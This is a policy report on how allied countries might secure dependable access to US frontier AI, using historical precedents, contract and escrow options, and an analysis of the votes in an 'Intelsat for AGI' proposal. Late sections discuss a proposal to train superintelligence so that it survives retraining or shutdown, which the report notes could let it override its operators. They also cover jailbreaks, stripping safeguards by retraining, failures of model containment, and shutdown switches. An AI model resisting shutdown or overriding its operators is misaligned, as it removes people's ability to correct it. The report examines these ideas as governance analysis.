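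Ariane first flew in 1979 and later won most of the world's commercial launches. In 1984 the American company Transpace Carriers complained to the US government that Ariane's prices were unfair. Ariane improved Europe's bargaining position, and it also meant that European satellite owners no longer needed American permission to reach orbit. It came too late for Symphonie, whose owners had to accept the old American terms before Ariane was built.

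### Britain and the bomb

Britain began as the stronger partner in nuclear research. In 1941 a British scientific committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and the government passed its report to the Americans. When President Roosevelt proposed collaborating that autumn, the British responded coolly. By early 1943 the American project was far larger and the United States was restricting what it shared. Winston Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement that August, but he had to let the American president decide what commercial use Britain could make of the work after the war.

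President Roosevelt's personal promise of nuclear cooperation did not protect Britain against a later change in American law. In September 1944 he and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war unless they ended it jointly. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. Most members of Congress did not know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any country.

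Britain could still use what its scientists had learned. About two dozen had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and several joined the bomb project that the British government approved in January 1947. Britain also had leverage through its claim on uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which it bought jointly with the United States. In January 1948, when the Americans were short of ore, Britain let them have the Congo's output for the next two years. It also gave up its wartime right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. In exchange, it got information on only a few technical subjects and none on weapon design.

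Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they have shared weapon designs ever since. This appears to be the clearest case of a country getting better terms because it had a better alternative.

But Sputnik is a serious rival explanation. Its launch on 4 October 1957 showed that Soviet rockets might soon reach American cities. Three weeks later, President Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test came two weeks after that promise. Eisenhower also disliked the 1946 ban and wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, when he had forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt.

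Sputnik probably explains the timing of the agreement better than the British tests do, because it led Congress to offer the deal. Only Britain got the agreement, apparently because the amended law allowed the president to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and no other ally had. Britain's hydrogen bomb tests of late 1957 and 1958 may then have affected how much the Americans were willing to discuss.

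Building a bomb was not enough to get France American help with its nuclear forces. France tested one in 1960, and by the law's main standard it was becoming a candidate for treatment similar to Britain's. But a 1964 American directive opposed helping France's nuclear forces, which President de Gaulle was building to be independent of Washington. American assistance began only in the 1970s, in secret. Britain and France had both improved their alternatives to American help, but the United States trusted Britain more and expected it to use its weapons alongside American ones.

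Better terms also made Britain more dependent on the United States. In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile and planned to buy the American Skybolt instead. Two years later the United States cancelled Skybolt for its own reasons, leaving Britain without a new way to deliver its nuclear bombs. Prime Minister Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles, which was a good outcome, but he had to ask from a weak position.

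### Reactor fuel

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope that splits easily than natural uranium does. Until the early 1970s, the United States did nearly all the enriching for non-communist countries. A reactor's owner could buy raw uranium elsewhere but usually still needed an American government plant to enrich it.

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission began requiring long-term contracts, which customers had to sign about eight years before the first delivery. In mid-1974 it stopped taking new orders because it had committed all its planned capacity. Foreign utilities planning reactors could no longer place orders with the only supplier they knew. The cause was a shortage, not a political sanction, so the episode resembles a developer running out of chips more than it does the June order against Anthropic.

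European countries were already building alternatives. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, through the company that became Urenco. France launched another joint company, Eurodif, in 1973. Both decisions came before the Americans stopped taking new orders, so the stoppage could not have caused them, but it did bring both companies more customers. The oil crisis also helped by making governments want nuclear power and distrust imported energy. The Soviet Union also began selling enrichment to Western Europe in the early 1970s.

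American commercial terms improved after that. By the 1980s customers had several suppliers, and in 1984 the US Department of Energy offered a more flexible contract to keep the customers it had left. This fits the theory better than any other change described here, because the alternative suppliers were operating by then. But many countries had cancelled reactors, which left too much enrichment capacity, and a seller with idle plants would probably have made concessions anyway.

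The United States tightened its political conditions for supplying nuclear fuel after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, a country without recognised nuclear weapons had to accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities before it could receive American fuel. The rule also applied to existing customers. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but India refused the inspections and American deliveries ended in the early 1980s. France took over the supply in 1982, with American consent.

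India's experience shows the limits of both a long contract and a second supplier. The contract did not prevent Congress from changing the conditions halfway through. France was willing to take over supply, but other suppliers were adopting similar rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's test. By 1992 its members had agreed to require the same full inspections for new supply. Competition among suppliers had given ordinary customers better prices and contracts, but it was much less help to a country that all the suppliers distrusted.

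Owning part of a supplier did not always secure access either. Iran invested in Eurodif in the 1970s in return for a right to about 10% of its output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the country's nuclear programme and stopped paying. It later wanted the fuel but did not get any. France and Iran settled the financial dispute in 1991. This case is discouraging for governments that hope to secure access to AI by buying shares in its developers, although few customers are likely to fall out with their supplier so badly.

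The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) created a fuel bank, a reserve of uranium for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. The investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million towards it in 2006 through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity, on condition that governments contribute $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and the uranium arrived at its site in Kazakhstan in 2019. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, enough for one full load of fuel for a typical large reactor.

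A country can buy from the uranium bank only if an exceptional disruption has cut off its supply and it cannot find a replacement on the market. It must also have an inspection agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved problem under that agreement. The IAEA's director general decides whether a country meets these criteria, so the country does not need to win a vote during the crisis. It pays the market price and still has to find a factory to turn the uranium into fuel rods.

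No country appears to have used the bank. This is probably because the ordinary market has worked, though the bank may instead have deterred suppliers from cutting customers off. Some developing countries were suspicious of the idea at first because they feared having to give up the right to enrich uranium themselves, but the final version did not require them to.

### GPS and Galileo

The US armed forces own and run the Global Positioning System (GPS), which anyone with a receiver can use for free. During the 1990s they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres. European governments had no say in this, and they worried that their aircraft, ships and telephone networks would come to depend on a signal that a foreign military could degrade or switch off.

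In February 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, a satellite navigation system independent of GPS. In May 2000 President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals. Competition from Galileo may have brought the date forward, but Clinton had already announced in 1996 that he intended to end the errors within a decade. The errors had also become rather pointless, which was a good reason to end them even without Galileo. Ground stations could measure them and broadcast corrections, as the US Coast Guard was already doing.

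Galileo's effect is easier to see in the negotiations that followed. American officials at first opposed the project. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to warn his European counterparts that one of its planned signals could interfere with a new American military signal. The United States would then be unable to jam Galileo in a war without also jamming its own signal. European transport ministers approved funding for the project anyway in March 2002.

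Two years later the two sides signed an agreement. The Europeans moved the signal, and both adopted a common design for civilian signals so that one receiver could easily use both systems. Europe had only a plan and a budget at the time. The first Galileo test satellite launched in 2005, and service did not begin until December 2016. As with Intelsat, the United States negotiated over an alternative that did not yet exist, though here it also had an immediate military reason to want a deal.

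In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to introduce deliberate errors into the civilian signal. This meant giving up the capability as well as the policy of using it. The United States can still jam the signal in a particular area.

In July 2019 Galileo's service failed for almost a week, but most users barely noticed because their receivers also used GPS. Using both systems protects users better than using either alone, an advantage that a purely national replacement would not have offered.

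Britain contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. After it voted to leave the EU, the other members refused to give it full access to the secure signal meant for governments and armed forces, and Britain gave up its claim to a role in 2018. It considered building its own system for an estimated £3–5 billion but dropped the plan in 2020. A country that joins a project to escape dependence on the United States can still be cut off by its partners in that project.

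### How frontier AI differs

The allies needed years to build each alternative, and American terms changed at very different points in the process.

| Technology | Work on the alternative began | Alternative worked | American terms changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and launchers | 1967 (Symphonie), 1973 (Ariane) | 1974, 1979 | 1971: new voting terms agreed |
| Nuclear weapons | 1947 | 1952 | 1958: sharing resumed |
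| Enriched uranium | 1970 | Late 1970s | 1978: stricter export conditions; 1984: easier contracts |
| Satellite navigation | 2002, when funding was approved | 2016 | 2004: agreement on signals |

Even the British bomb took nearly six years. Six years before Anthropic released Fable 5, the most advanced language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which would be useless as a substitute today. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year. At that minimum rate, matching the frontier would cost 64 times as much at the end of a six-year project as at the start. That growth may well slow down, but a government planning an AI equivalent of Ariane can't assume that the frontier will stop advancing during the project.

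Speed also helps partners. A ministry today can download an open-weight model within months of the release of its closed equivalent, whereas nobody in 1968 could obtain a substitute rocket that quickly. A country that only needs to get through a short dispute is therefore better off than Symphonie's owners were, though a country that wants the best model is not.

The United States agreed in 1964 to a later renegotiation partly because everyone expected its lead to shrink. Forethought notes that if American dominance in AI grows instead, Washington may be less willing to trade future control for early agreement. Partners would then have little reason to accept poor terms now in the hope of better ones later. They might do better to ask for more immediately, while the United States still needs their chip factories and chipmaking machines.

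Earlier arrangements also differed in who owned the technology. The US government owned the bomb designs, the enrichment plants and the GPS satellites, and it controlled the rockets. COMSAT was private, but Congress had created it for the purpose, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. When Washington agreed to supply something, it could usually do so itself. Frontier models belong to companies that were not created by treaty. A partner would need both the government's permission and the company's cooperation, and the government can refuse permission much more easily than it can make a company provide a good service.

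The earlier technologies also left partners with something after each delivery. British scientists took home what they had learned at Los Alamos, a launched satellite stayed in orbit, and a reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings. A partner that uses a model through an API depends on the developer to serve every request. GPS is the closest comparison because its users also need a continuous supply, but GPS receivers send nothing back to the satellites. The signal therefore doesn't reveal who is using it, and the United States could degrade it for everyone or jam it in one area. An AI developer can identify its customers and cut off a single ministry.

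## Can access be made hard to withdraw?

A partner country that can't build its own alternative can still ask the provider state to make access harder to withdraw. Proposals range from a contract clause to a copy of the model's weights on the partner's own machines. They differ mainly in what the provider state would have to do to stop the service.

The table shows what a partner country's ministries could still use if the US Commerce Department wrote to an American developer, as it did in June 2026, and barred it from giving that country its best model, any updates or any technical help. In this scenario, the order takes effect the next day and has no end date.

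| Arrangement | To stop the service, the provider state must | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract | Order the developer to stop | Nothing | Nothing, unless a court suspends the order | Nothing, but perhaps some compensation |
| Government agreement with 60 days' notice | Wait, claim an emergency, or break its word | The full service, if it honours the notice | The full service, on the same condition | Nothing, unless talks succeeded |
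| Local data centre with an American operator | Order the operator to stop | Nothing | Open-weight models, if the host has taken over the chips | The same, with no replacement chips |
| Weights in escrow | Block their release, or frighten off whoever would run them | Probably nothing yet | The deposited model, if chips and staff were ready | An ageing model |
| Weights run by the partner | Persuade or force the partner to stop | The model, without support | The same | A model a year behind |
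| Reciprocal supply | Accept the loss of the partner's goods | Nothing | Probably nothing | Full access, if the provider state gave in |

### What a contract can do

A ministry's contract with a developer is weak protection, because the US government is not a party to it and can override it. Leicht adds that a customer usually can't enforce the precise conditions of ordinary API access, and that young developers are still changing their prices and products. A large customer could negotiate firmer terms, but the developer would still obey an export order, and contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops service because the law requires it.

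A better contract would specify who pays for a stoppage. The developer could agree to refund fees and cover the cost of moving to another supplier, even if a government ordered the stoppage. Benefit claims would still go unprocessed on the first day, but the developer would have a financial reason to fight the order.

The contract should also cover the developer's own decisions to withdraw access. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for Israel's defence ministry, citing its terms of service and its policy against mass surveillance of civilians. A promise that covered only state orders would not protect a government against such a decision.

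### Microsoft's European commitments

In April 2025, during a trade dispute between the United States and the EU, Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud operations, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, in court if necessary. It said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), written by two Microsoft executives, reports that the company has made the commitment legally binding in those contracts.

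Microsoft's promise to sue does not guarantee continued service, because the company would have to obey a valid order unless a judge suspended it, and American judges are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security. The promise still has some value. The only lawsuit in June came from a customer and produced no ruling, whereas a developer with a duty to sue might have obtained one. But suing might also have delayed the return of the models, since Anthropic got them back by negotiating with the department it would have been suing.

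Microsoft's clause probably wouldn't have applied in June anyway. It covers orders to stop cloud operations, and the cloud platforms kept running when one developer's models became unavailable on them. The announcement also doesn't extend the clause to private customers such as banks.

Microsoft said it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give its European partners the legal right to use them, so that they could take over if it lost in court. Its president, Brad Smith, said these arrangements would begin "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune, so customers could be without service between the order and the ruling. The partners would also need data centres and engineers who know the code. Two ventures, Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany, already have local staff to run Microsoft services. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel describe a new crisis partnership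 with Delos but don't mention the Swiss repository, so it is unclear how far that plan has got.

Microsoft promised to store its code but said nothing about model weights, which is the larger gap for frontier AI. A European partner might use the code to restart email and file storage, but couldn't run Fable with it.

### The prosecutor's email

Weeks after Microsoft's announcement, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, had lost access to his email. The report, published by PBS as *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025), linked the loss to sanctions President Trump had imposed on him in February.

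Accounts differ on who disconnected Khan. The Associated Press said that Microsoft had blocked his account. Smith replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. But a Microsoft spokesperson told heise that the company had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, Microsoft said the court itself had moved Khan to the Swiss provider Proton. The court declined to comment.

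In every version, Khan lost his account while the rest of the court kept its service. The case is weak evidence that Washington can cut off a whole institution's service, but it suggests that sanctions on one person can end his service without an order aimed at his supplier. Microsoft's lawyers have reportedly since concluded that the customer decides which of its employees may use the service. Under that reading, the court would have to decide whether to disconnect the next sanctioned official.

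A larger test came on 9 October 2026, when the United States sanctioned the court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that American companies may now deal with the court only under an exemption or a licence. The Treasury's sanctions office issued general licences, which are standing permissions for certain kinds of business. One allows most routine dealings, including rent and salaries, until 7 April 2027. Another allows email, cloud storage, cybersecurity and business software, with no stated end date.

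Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, sees the software licence as a sign that the United States may leave email running even when it sanctions a body in an allied country. He thinks Washington wants to avoid strengthening the European case for independence from American technology, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). That is plausible, but the licence excludes exports that other American rules control, so it would not cover a frontier model that the Commerce Department had restricted as it did in June.

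European suppliers may withdraw too. The Russian trade publication CNews reported in September, in *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), that the Dutch cloud company ProcoliX had given up its contracts with the International Criminal Court (ICC). It attributed such decisions to fear of American sanctions, although the United States had not yet sanctioned the court itself. Foreign companies that support a sanctioned body risk sanctions themselves. They may also rely on American suppliers, and Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned ICC judge, warned in IO+'s *How a French judge exposes your tech dependency* (2026) that one American link can block a whole service. A company asked to run Microsoft's code from Switzerland would have to weigh the same risks.

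The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with certain US sanctions. The EU had not applied it to the US sanctions on the ICC when the court's registrar asked for clarity in October, according to UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*. If it did, a company with business in both the EU and the US might have to break either EU or US law.

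The court's own preparations depended less on other people's promises and, in bargaining terms, improved its interim fallback. The court paid salaries several months ahead, replaced Microsoft's office software with the German-made openDesk, and reorganised its finances to avoid the dollar and American banks.

### Notice between governments

An agreement between governments could require the United States to give notice and consult before any suspension. With 60 days' notice, the ministries would keep the newest model, with updates and support, for two months after tonight's letter. They could use that time to test a replacement while diplomats tried to settle the dispute. No other arrangement in the table keeps the full service running for that long.

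Leicht proposes national framework agreements with the developers, backed by governments. Each would set out what the state receives directly and the terms on which local companies can buy access. He thinks existing Stargate deals are mostly too small to supply a whole economy. The closest example he found was the UK–US technology deal, which had stalled when he wrote.

The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, and the June order would have been issued under it, so the wording of that exception matters more than the length of the notice period. An agreement signed by a president would probably leave the Commerce Department's legal powers unchanged unless Congress wrote the notice period into export law. Even then, a later Congress could repeal it, much as Congress once changed the terms of India's 30-year fuel contract.

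### Hosting in return for access

Forethought suggests that partner countries build secure data centres with frontier developers in return for guaranteed access. It argues that the developers would gain too, because capacity abroad would give them more bargaining power with their own government. But the developers would still have to obey an export order from that government, including at their foreign sites.

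Whether the host country can keep using a model depends on what its local data center contains. If the weights stay in the United States, ministries still send their requests abroad, and the local chips may be doing other work. If the data center holds an encrypted copy of the weights, the chips need a digital key to load it. A developer that keeps the keys in its own country can stop issuing them, and the copy becomes unusable the next time the machines restart. The software that authorizes users may also have to connect to a server in California.

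Microsoft lets European customers hold their own encryption keys. These keys protect customers' documents from outsiders, including Microsoft, but holding them doesn't entitle a customer to a working copy of a model.

The host could seize the site and run an open-weight model on its chips, perhaps within a few weeks. It would then face compensation claims and would probably receive no more American chips. A better deal would put the weights and keys in the country from the start, reserve capacity for the host and let local staff run the site without outside help. The host could test this by disconnecting the site for a day and checking whether its ministries can still work.

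The technology to make access hard to withdraw exists. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel write that Microsoft can run AI models on a customer's own machines with no outside connection. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 11,000 open and commercial models, but Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel don't say whether the newest closed ones are available in this form.

Even a well-designed site would lose updates under tonight's order, including fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks. Leicht also warns against data centres that tie a country to one developer, since they would help that developer raise its prices.

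### Escrow and local copies

Under an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the model's weights and releases them if the developer stops supplying the service. How soon the partner's ministries regain access depends on what triggers the release. If the holder has to wait for a court to rule against the developer, the ministries could be without the model for months. If it releases the weights after 24 hours without service, they could start the model the next day, provided they already had the chips and had practised. The developer would also need to deposit each new version, or the partner might receive an outdated one.

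The United States could try to block the release by claiming that its export law covers the weights wherever they are. It could also threaten the holder. In August 2026 it designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian hosting collective, as a terrorist organisation. Cybernews reports that the group lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and an account at an Italian bank, and announced within days that it would close. Treating an allied government this way would have much worse consequences for the United States, so the weights would be safer with a ministry than with a small company.

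A partner that already runs the weights doesn't need anyone to release them, but it still depends on the provider state for chips and the model's next version.

Developers might agree more readily to deposit an older model, such as the Claude Opus 4.8 that stayed online in June. But if that model trailed the frontier by more than the best open-weight models do, the ministry could download one at least as good for free. The deposited model would still suit a government that won't use Chinese models or whose software already works with it.

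### Access in exchange for supplies

Partners could also make their own supplies conditional on access. Chatham House recommends agreements in which a country offers frontier companies its specialised capabilities in exchange for long-term access to models or computing power. Forethought describes a larger bargain between governments, in which allies keep supplying chips as long as the United States keeps supplying frontier AI.

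An agreement that frees a partner from delivering supplies if its access stops needs no court to enforce it. This could discourage a suspension, but it wouldn't immediately restore access if one happened, and withholding some supplies would take months to have an effect. It could also turn a genuine safety problem into a trade war if it made no allowance for short, justified suspensions.

Forethought worries that the United States might break the bargain once it had very powerful AI and no longer needed allied chips. To address this, it suggests giving allies a way to disable American data centres.

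### Why a provider would refuse

American officials and developers have good reasons to keep the weights in the United States. Each extra site gives thieves more staff and networks to target, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. A thief could pass to a rival state what the export controls were supposed to withhold.

The developer would also be less able to detect misuse. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign that used its coding agent, but it could not have seen similar activity on a foreign ministry's own machines. Someone who controls the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

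A developer may need to withdraw an unsafe model quickly. Anthropic fixed the June jailbreak with a new classifier on its own service. If twenty governments had been running their own copies, each would have had to install the fix, and some might have been slow. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain capable models. OpenAI failed to contain its own models in July 2026, and a ministry with less experience could easily do worse. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems, so a partner could earn some trust by showing it does this well.

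These are strong arguments against handing over the newest weights, but they have little force against paying compensation, giving reasons or consulting an ally, because none of these exposes anything to theft.

### Limits on suspension

An agreement could let the provider state suspend access immediately, but only for certain reasons. These might include a confirmed theft, serious misuse by a named customer or a newly discovered danger in the model, but not an unrelated dispute, such as one over food standards. The agreement could also limit the response to the problem, much as Microsoft disabled particular services for Israel's defence ministry but continued its cybersecurity work in the country.

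Independent reviewers could then examine the evidence. The main factual dispute in June was whether other models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak, and testers could have checked this. Britain and the United States published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, so a panel of allied testers could probably report on a narrow question within days. Washington is unlikely to let such a panel overrule it on national security, but a published finding would still have helped allies who had to choose between Anthropic's account and that of people close to the administration.

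If suspensions of access expired automatically, the provider state would be under pressure to decide whether to continue them. A suspension might lapse after 14 days unless officials renewed it with written reasons, so inaction would restore access. Under the ICC sanctions, inaction has the opposite effect. The ban has no end date, but the main permission to deal with the court expires in April 2027, and the court will lose most routine services if nobody acts. The State Department says it may adjust the permission depending on whether member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns.

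But officials can make renewal routine. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. An agreement could make routine renewal harder by requiring a new review each time or moving the decision to a more senior official.

Woodward and Rogoyski think a provider state's assurances are "never fully credible", and cite Europe's decision to build Galileo despite its long alliance with the United States. They consider the problem worse for AI because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors. They still recommend negotiated guarantees as one layer of protection among several, which seems right. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch". A published list of grounds for withdrawing access and a fixed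 expiry date would probably do more than this pushback to reassure allies.

### Building the promise into the model

Forethought's most speculative proposal concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If the United States built it first, the country might become too powerful for its partners to enforce any agreement. Forethought therefore wants middle powers to demand that developers train such a system to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In a stronger version, developers would train it to ensure that those countries keep equal access to frontier AI.

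Forethought suggests that the United States would give up little by making a binding commitment. It could still become very rich and protect itself, and other countries would have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. But Forethought also acknowledges that a truly binding commitment would have to survive attempts to retrain the AI system, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. The United States would have to hand political and military power to an AI permanently, which could be deeply unpopular.

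Guaranteeing access would be harder than guaranteeing that a model refuses to help with an attack. If the developer were ordered to close the ministries' accounts, their requests would never reach the model, so training it to answer them wouldn't be enough. The model would also need control over the accounts and the data centre, and could then override its operators when they had a good reason to stop it. A model that only refused to help with an attack could leave people free to switch it off, but they could then use another system for the attack.

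Partners would also struggle to verify the commitment. Forethought says inspecting the training run would not be enough, because partners would need to know that no group of people, helped by other AIs, could later overpower the system. It compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. Even a simpler check would require inspectors to confirm that the tested model was the one in use, that it behaved the same outside the tests, and that the government had no secret model without the restriction.

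Forethought's nearer-term requests are easier to check. It wants partners to see the model specifications that set out how powerful AI used by the US government should behave. It also wants military AI to be designed to obey international law. Partners could compare a specification with the behaviour of any model they were allowed to test. Forethought advises them to start asking now, because they will have less leverage if the United States pulls further ahead.

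## How would a jointly governed AI project share control?

Partner countries could also ask for a share in running the developer, so that they would not have to rely on someone else's promise of access. The most detailed plan for this is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but the plan includes a draft treaty and is specific enough to work out who could outvote whom.

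The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would stop training frontier models separately, and the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. Ownership would be divided as follows:

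- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average.
- All countries in good standing would share 10%. A country loses its good standing if it trains a very large model without permission or attacks a member.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a project that allocates votes by ownership share, but only to countries. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. A few major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, which gives the other members real influence over them. The plan deliberately limits their influence to these decisions so that it is easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

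### Counting the votes

The United States could pass the two-thirds test without any other country's support if company shareholders can't vote. Forethought says it would have 52% of the votes, but that figure is its share of the ownership. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale and their shares didn't count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes.

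It is also unclear whether the 10% shared among countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members wouldn't have any. The American share of the votes therefore depends on who buys shares and which shares the treaty counts.

| Equity that counts | American share of the votes | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
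|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.7 |
| All but the 10 for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 |
| All but the 23 on sale | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' 67 | 77.6% | None |

With 52 points, the United States has the two-thirds majority it needs to act alone whenever the voting equity totals 78 points or less. Other countries can prevent this by buying more than 1 of the 23 points on sale if the reserved 10% carries votes, or more than 11 if it doesn't.

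The United States could also have its two-thirds of the votes from the first day. The 23% goes on sale in stages to pay for successive training runs, so none of it is sold at the start. Unless the treaty counts unsold shares in the total, Washington could choose the developer and approve the rules for the model's behaviour before any new voter joins. Even under Intelsat's first terms, the United States needed some votes from other members for important decisions.

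A different counting rule would give the partners far more power. Suppose companies hold the 23%, their shares stay in the total, and the reserved 10% can't vote. The United States then needs 14.7 points from eight founders that together hold 15, so any founder with more than a third of a point could block a major decision. Depending on what "vote share" means in the draft treaty, the United States could need the consent of no partners or nearly all of them.

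### Six of nine founders

In the main proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Each founder counts equally here regardless of its ownership share, so New Zealand's consent would count as much as Japan's. The United States would need five of the other eight founders to agree, and any four founders could block a decision.

The Five Eyes countries have only five votes, so they would need the support of at least one of the four chip-supply countries to pass a major decision. If those four voted together, they could block it. This limits the United States' control, though the US government could try to win over one of the four with a separate deal.

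The voting clause in the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. This may be an oversight, since the draft is supposed to spell out the main proposal, but almost all of the partners' guaranteed influence depends on the condition. Without it, if companies bought the 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, eight governments could pay for their part of the project and be unable to block any decision. The United States could then also change the remaining rules by itself, because treaty amendments are major decisions.

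Even with the condition, partners could block decisions but not pass any that the United States opposed, because they and all other voting countries would together hold at most 48% of the votes.

Countries outside the founding group would have less say than their share of the investment suggests. If France bought 10% of the project, it would probably have more votes than any founder except the United States, but it still wouldn't count towards the six. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment can have a seat on the board, and the reserved 10% would hardly help anyone reach that threshold. Half of that reserved share is divided equally between countries and half by population, so even India would get only about 0.9% if every country qualified. A founder could also miss out on a seat. If the eight divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold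 roughly 0.2%.

### Which decisions count as major?

The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the developer, limiting what the model may be trained to value, deploying a model, releasing its weights, admitting members, judging whether a country is in good standing, and enforcing the project's agreements. The list does not include suspending a member's access.

Suppose the project discovers a jailbreak like the one in June, and the American governor proposes to switch the model off outside the United States. A partner could argue that this is a deployment or enforcement decision, which needs six founders to agree, while the United States could call it a routine security measure. The draft doesn't say who would settle the argument. If the board settled it by simple majority, the United States would win.

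A veto over deployment is also poorly suited to a country that fears losing access. Four founders could keep a new model off the market, but they couldn't make the project start or keep selling it. To protect continued access, the treaty would have to require six founders to approve a suspension, perhaps after a short emergency period. Even a suspension that the United States wanted would then lapse unless five partners supported it.

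The draft gives members profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. It also lets countries in good standing buy API access to the models the project chooses to offer, but it does not oblige the project to supply its best model to anyone. The draft does not mention national export controls, although the companies doing the work would probably be American. Unless the treaty or an American law exempted the project, the Commerce Department could send the project's contractor a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, whatever the board had decided.

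Members would also give up some of their alternatives, because they would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. That is fifty times the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Approving a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could refuse to let Germany build a large model of its own even if the other eight founders were in favour.

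The first terms would last until five years after AGI is developed, or until 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might own enough chips to need its allies less, as Forethought notes elsewhere, so the allies would be wise to settle the voting rules at the start.

### Shutdown switches

The proposal adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut the data centres down.

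If each leader could use the switches alone, even the smallest founder could stop the whole project. That would make an American takeover less attractive, but one hacked account, coup or reckless prime minister could then switch off services in all nine countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an annotated version of the same proposal, says that the United States might not accept the switches. It offers a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, so a country with 2% of the chips could do little damage to anyone but itself.

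Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a more flexible system. Each country has a digital key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep working as long as enough messages arrive. If there were nine founders and the data centres required four messages, six countries would have to stop sending to shut them down. If they required six messages, any four countries could shut them down. The designers could therefore set the required number to match the voting rule, so that a group large enough to block a major decision could also shut down the data centres if Washington went ahead anyway.

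The shutdown switch has to withstand attempts to remove it. If the machines were in Texas, the United States could guard the site while its engineers worked on removing the switch. A safer design would put the check in the chips. Belfield describes a small extra processor that slows or stops the chip unless its certificate is regularly renewed. He expects such features to need further research before manufacturers can include them in new chips. The companies that design the best AI chips are mostly American, so partners would also need to inspect the design.

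A shutdown switch is of little use to a single country that has lost access. If the project cut off the Netherlands, the Dutch could threaten to shut down everyone's AI, but they would also be threatening the countries whose support they needed, and carrying out the threat wouldn't restore Dutch access.

### Who could run the model after a split?

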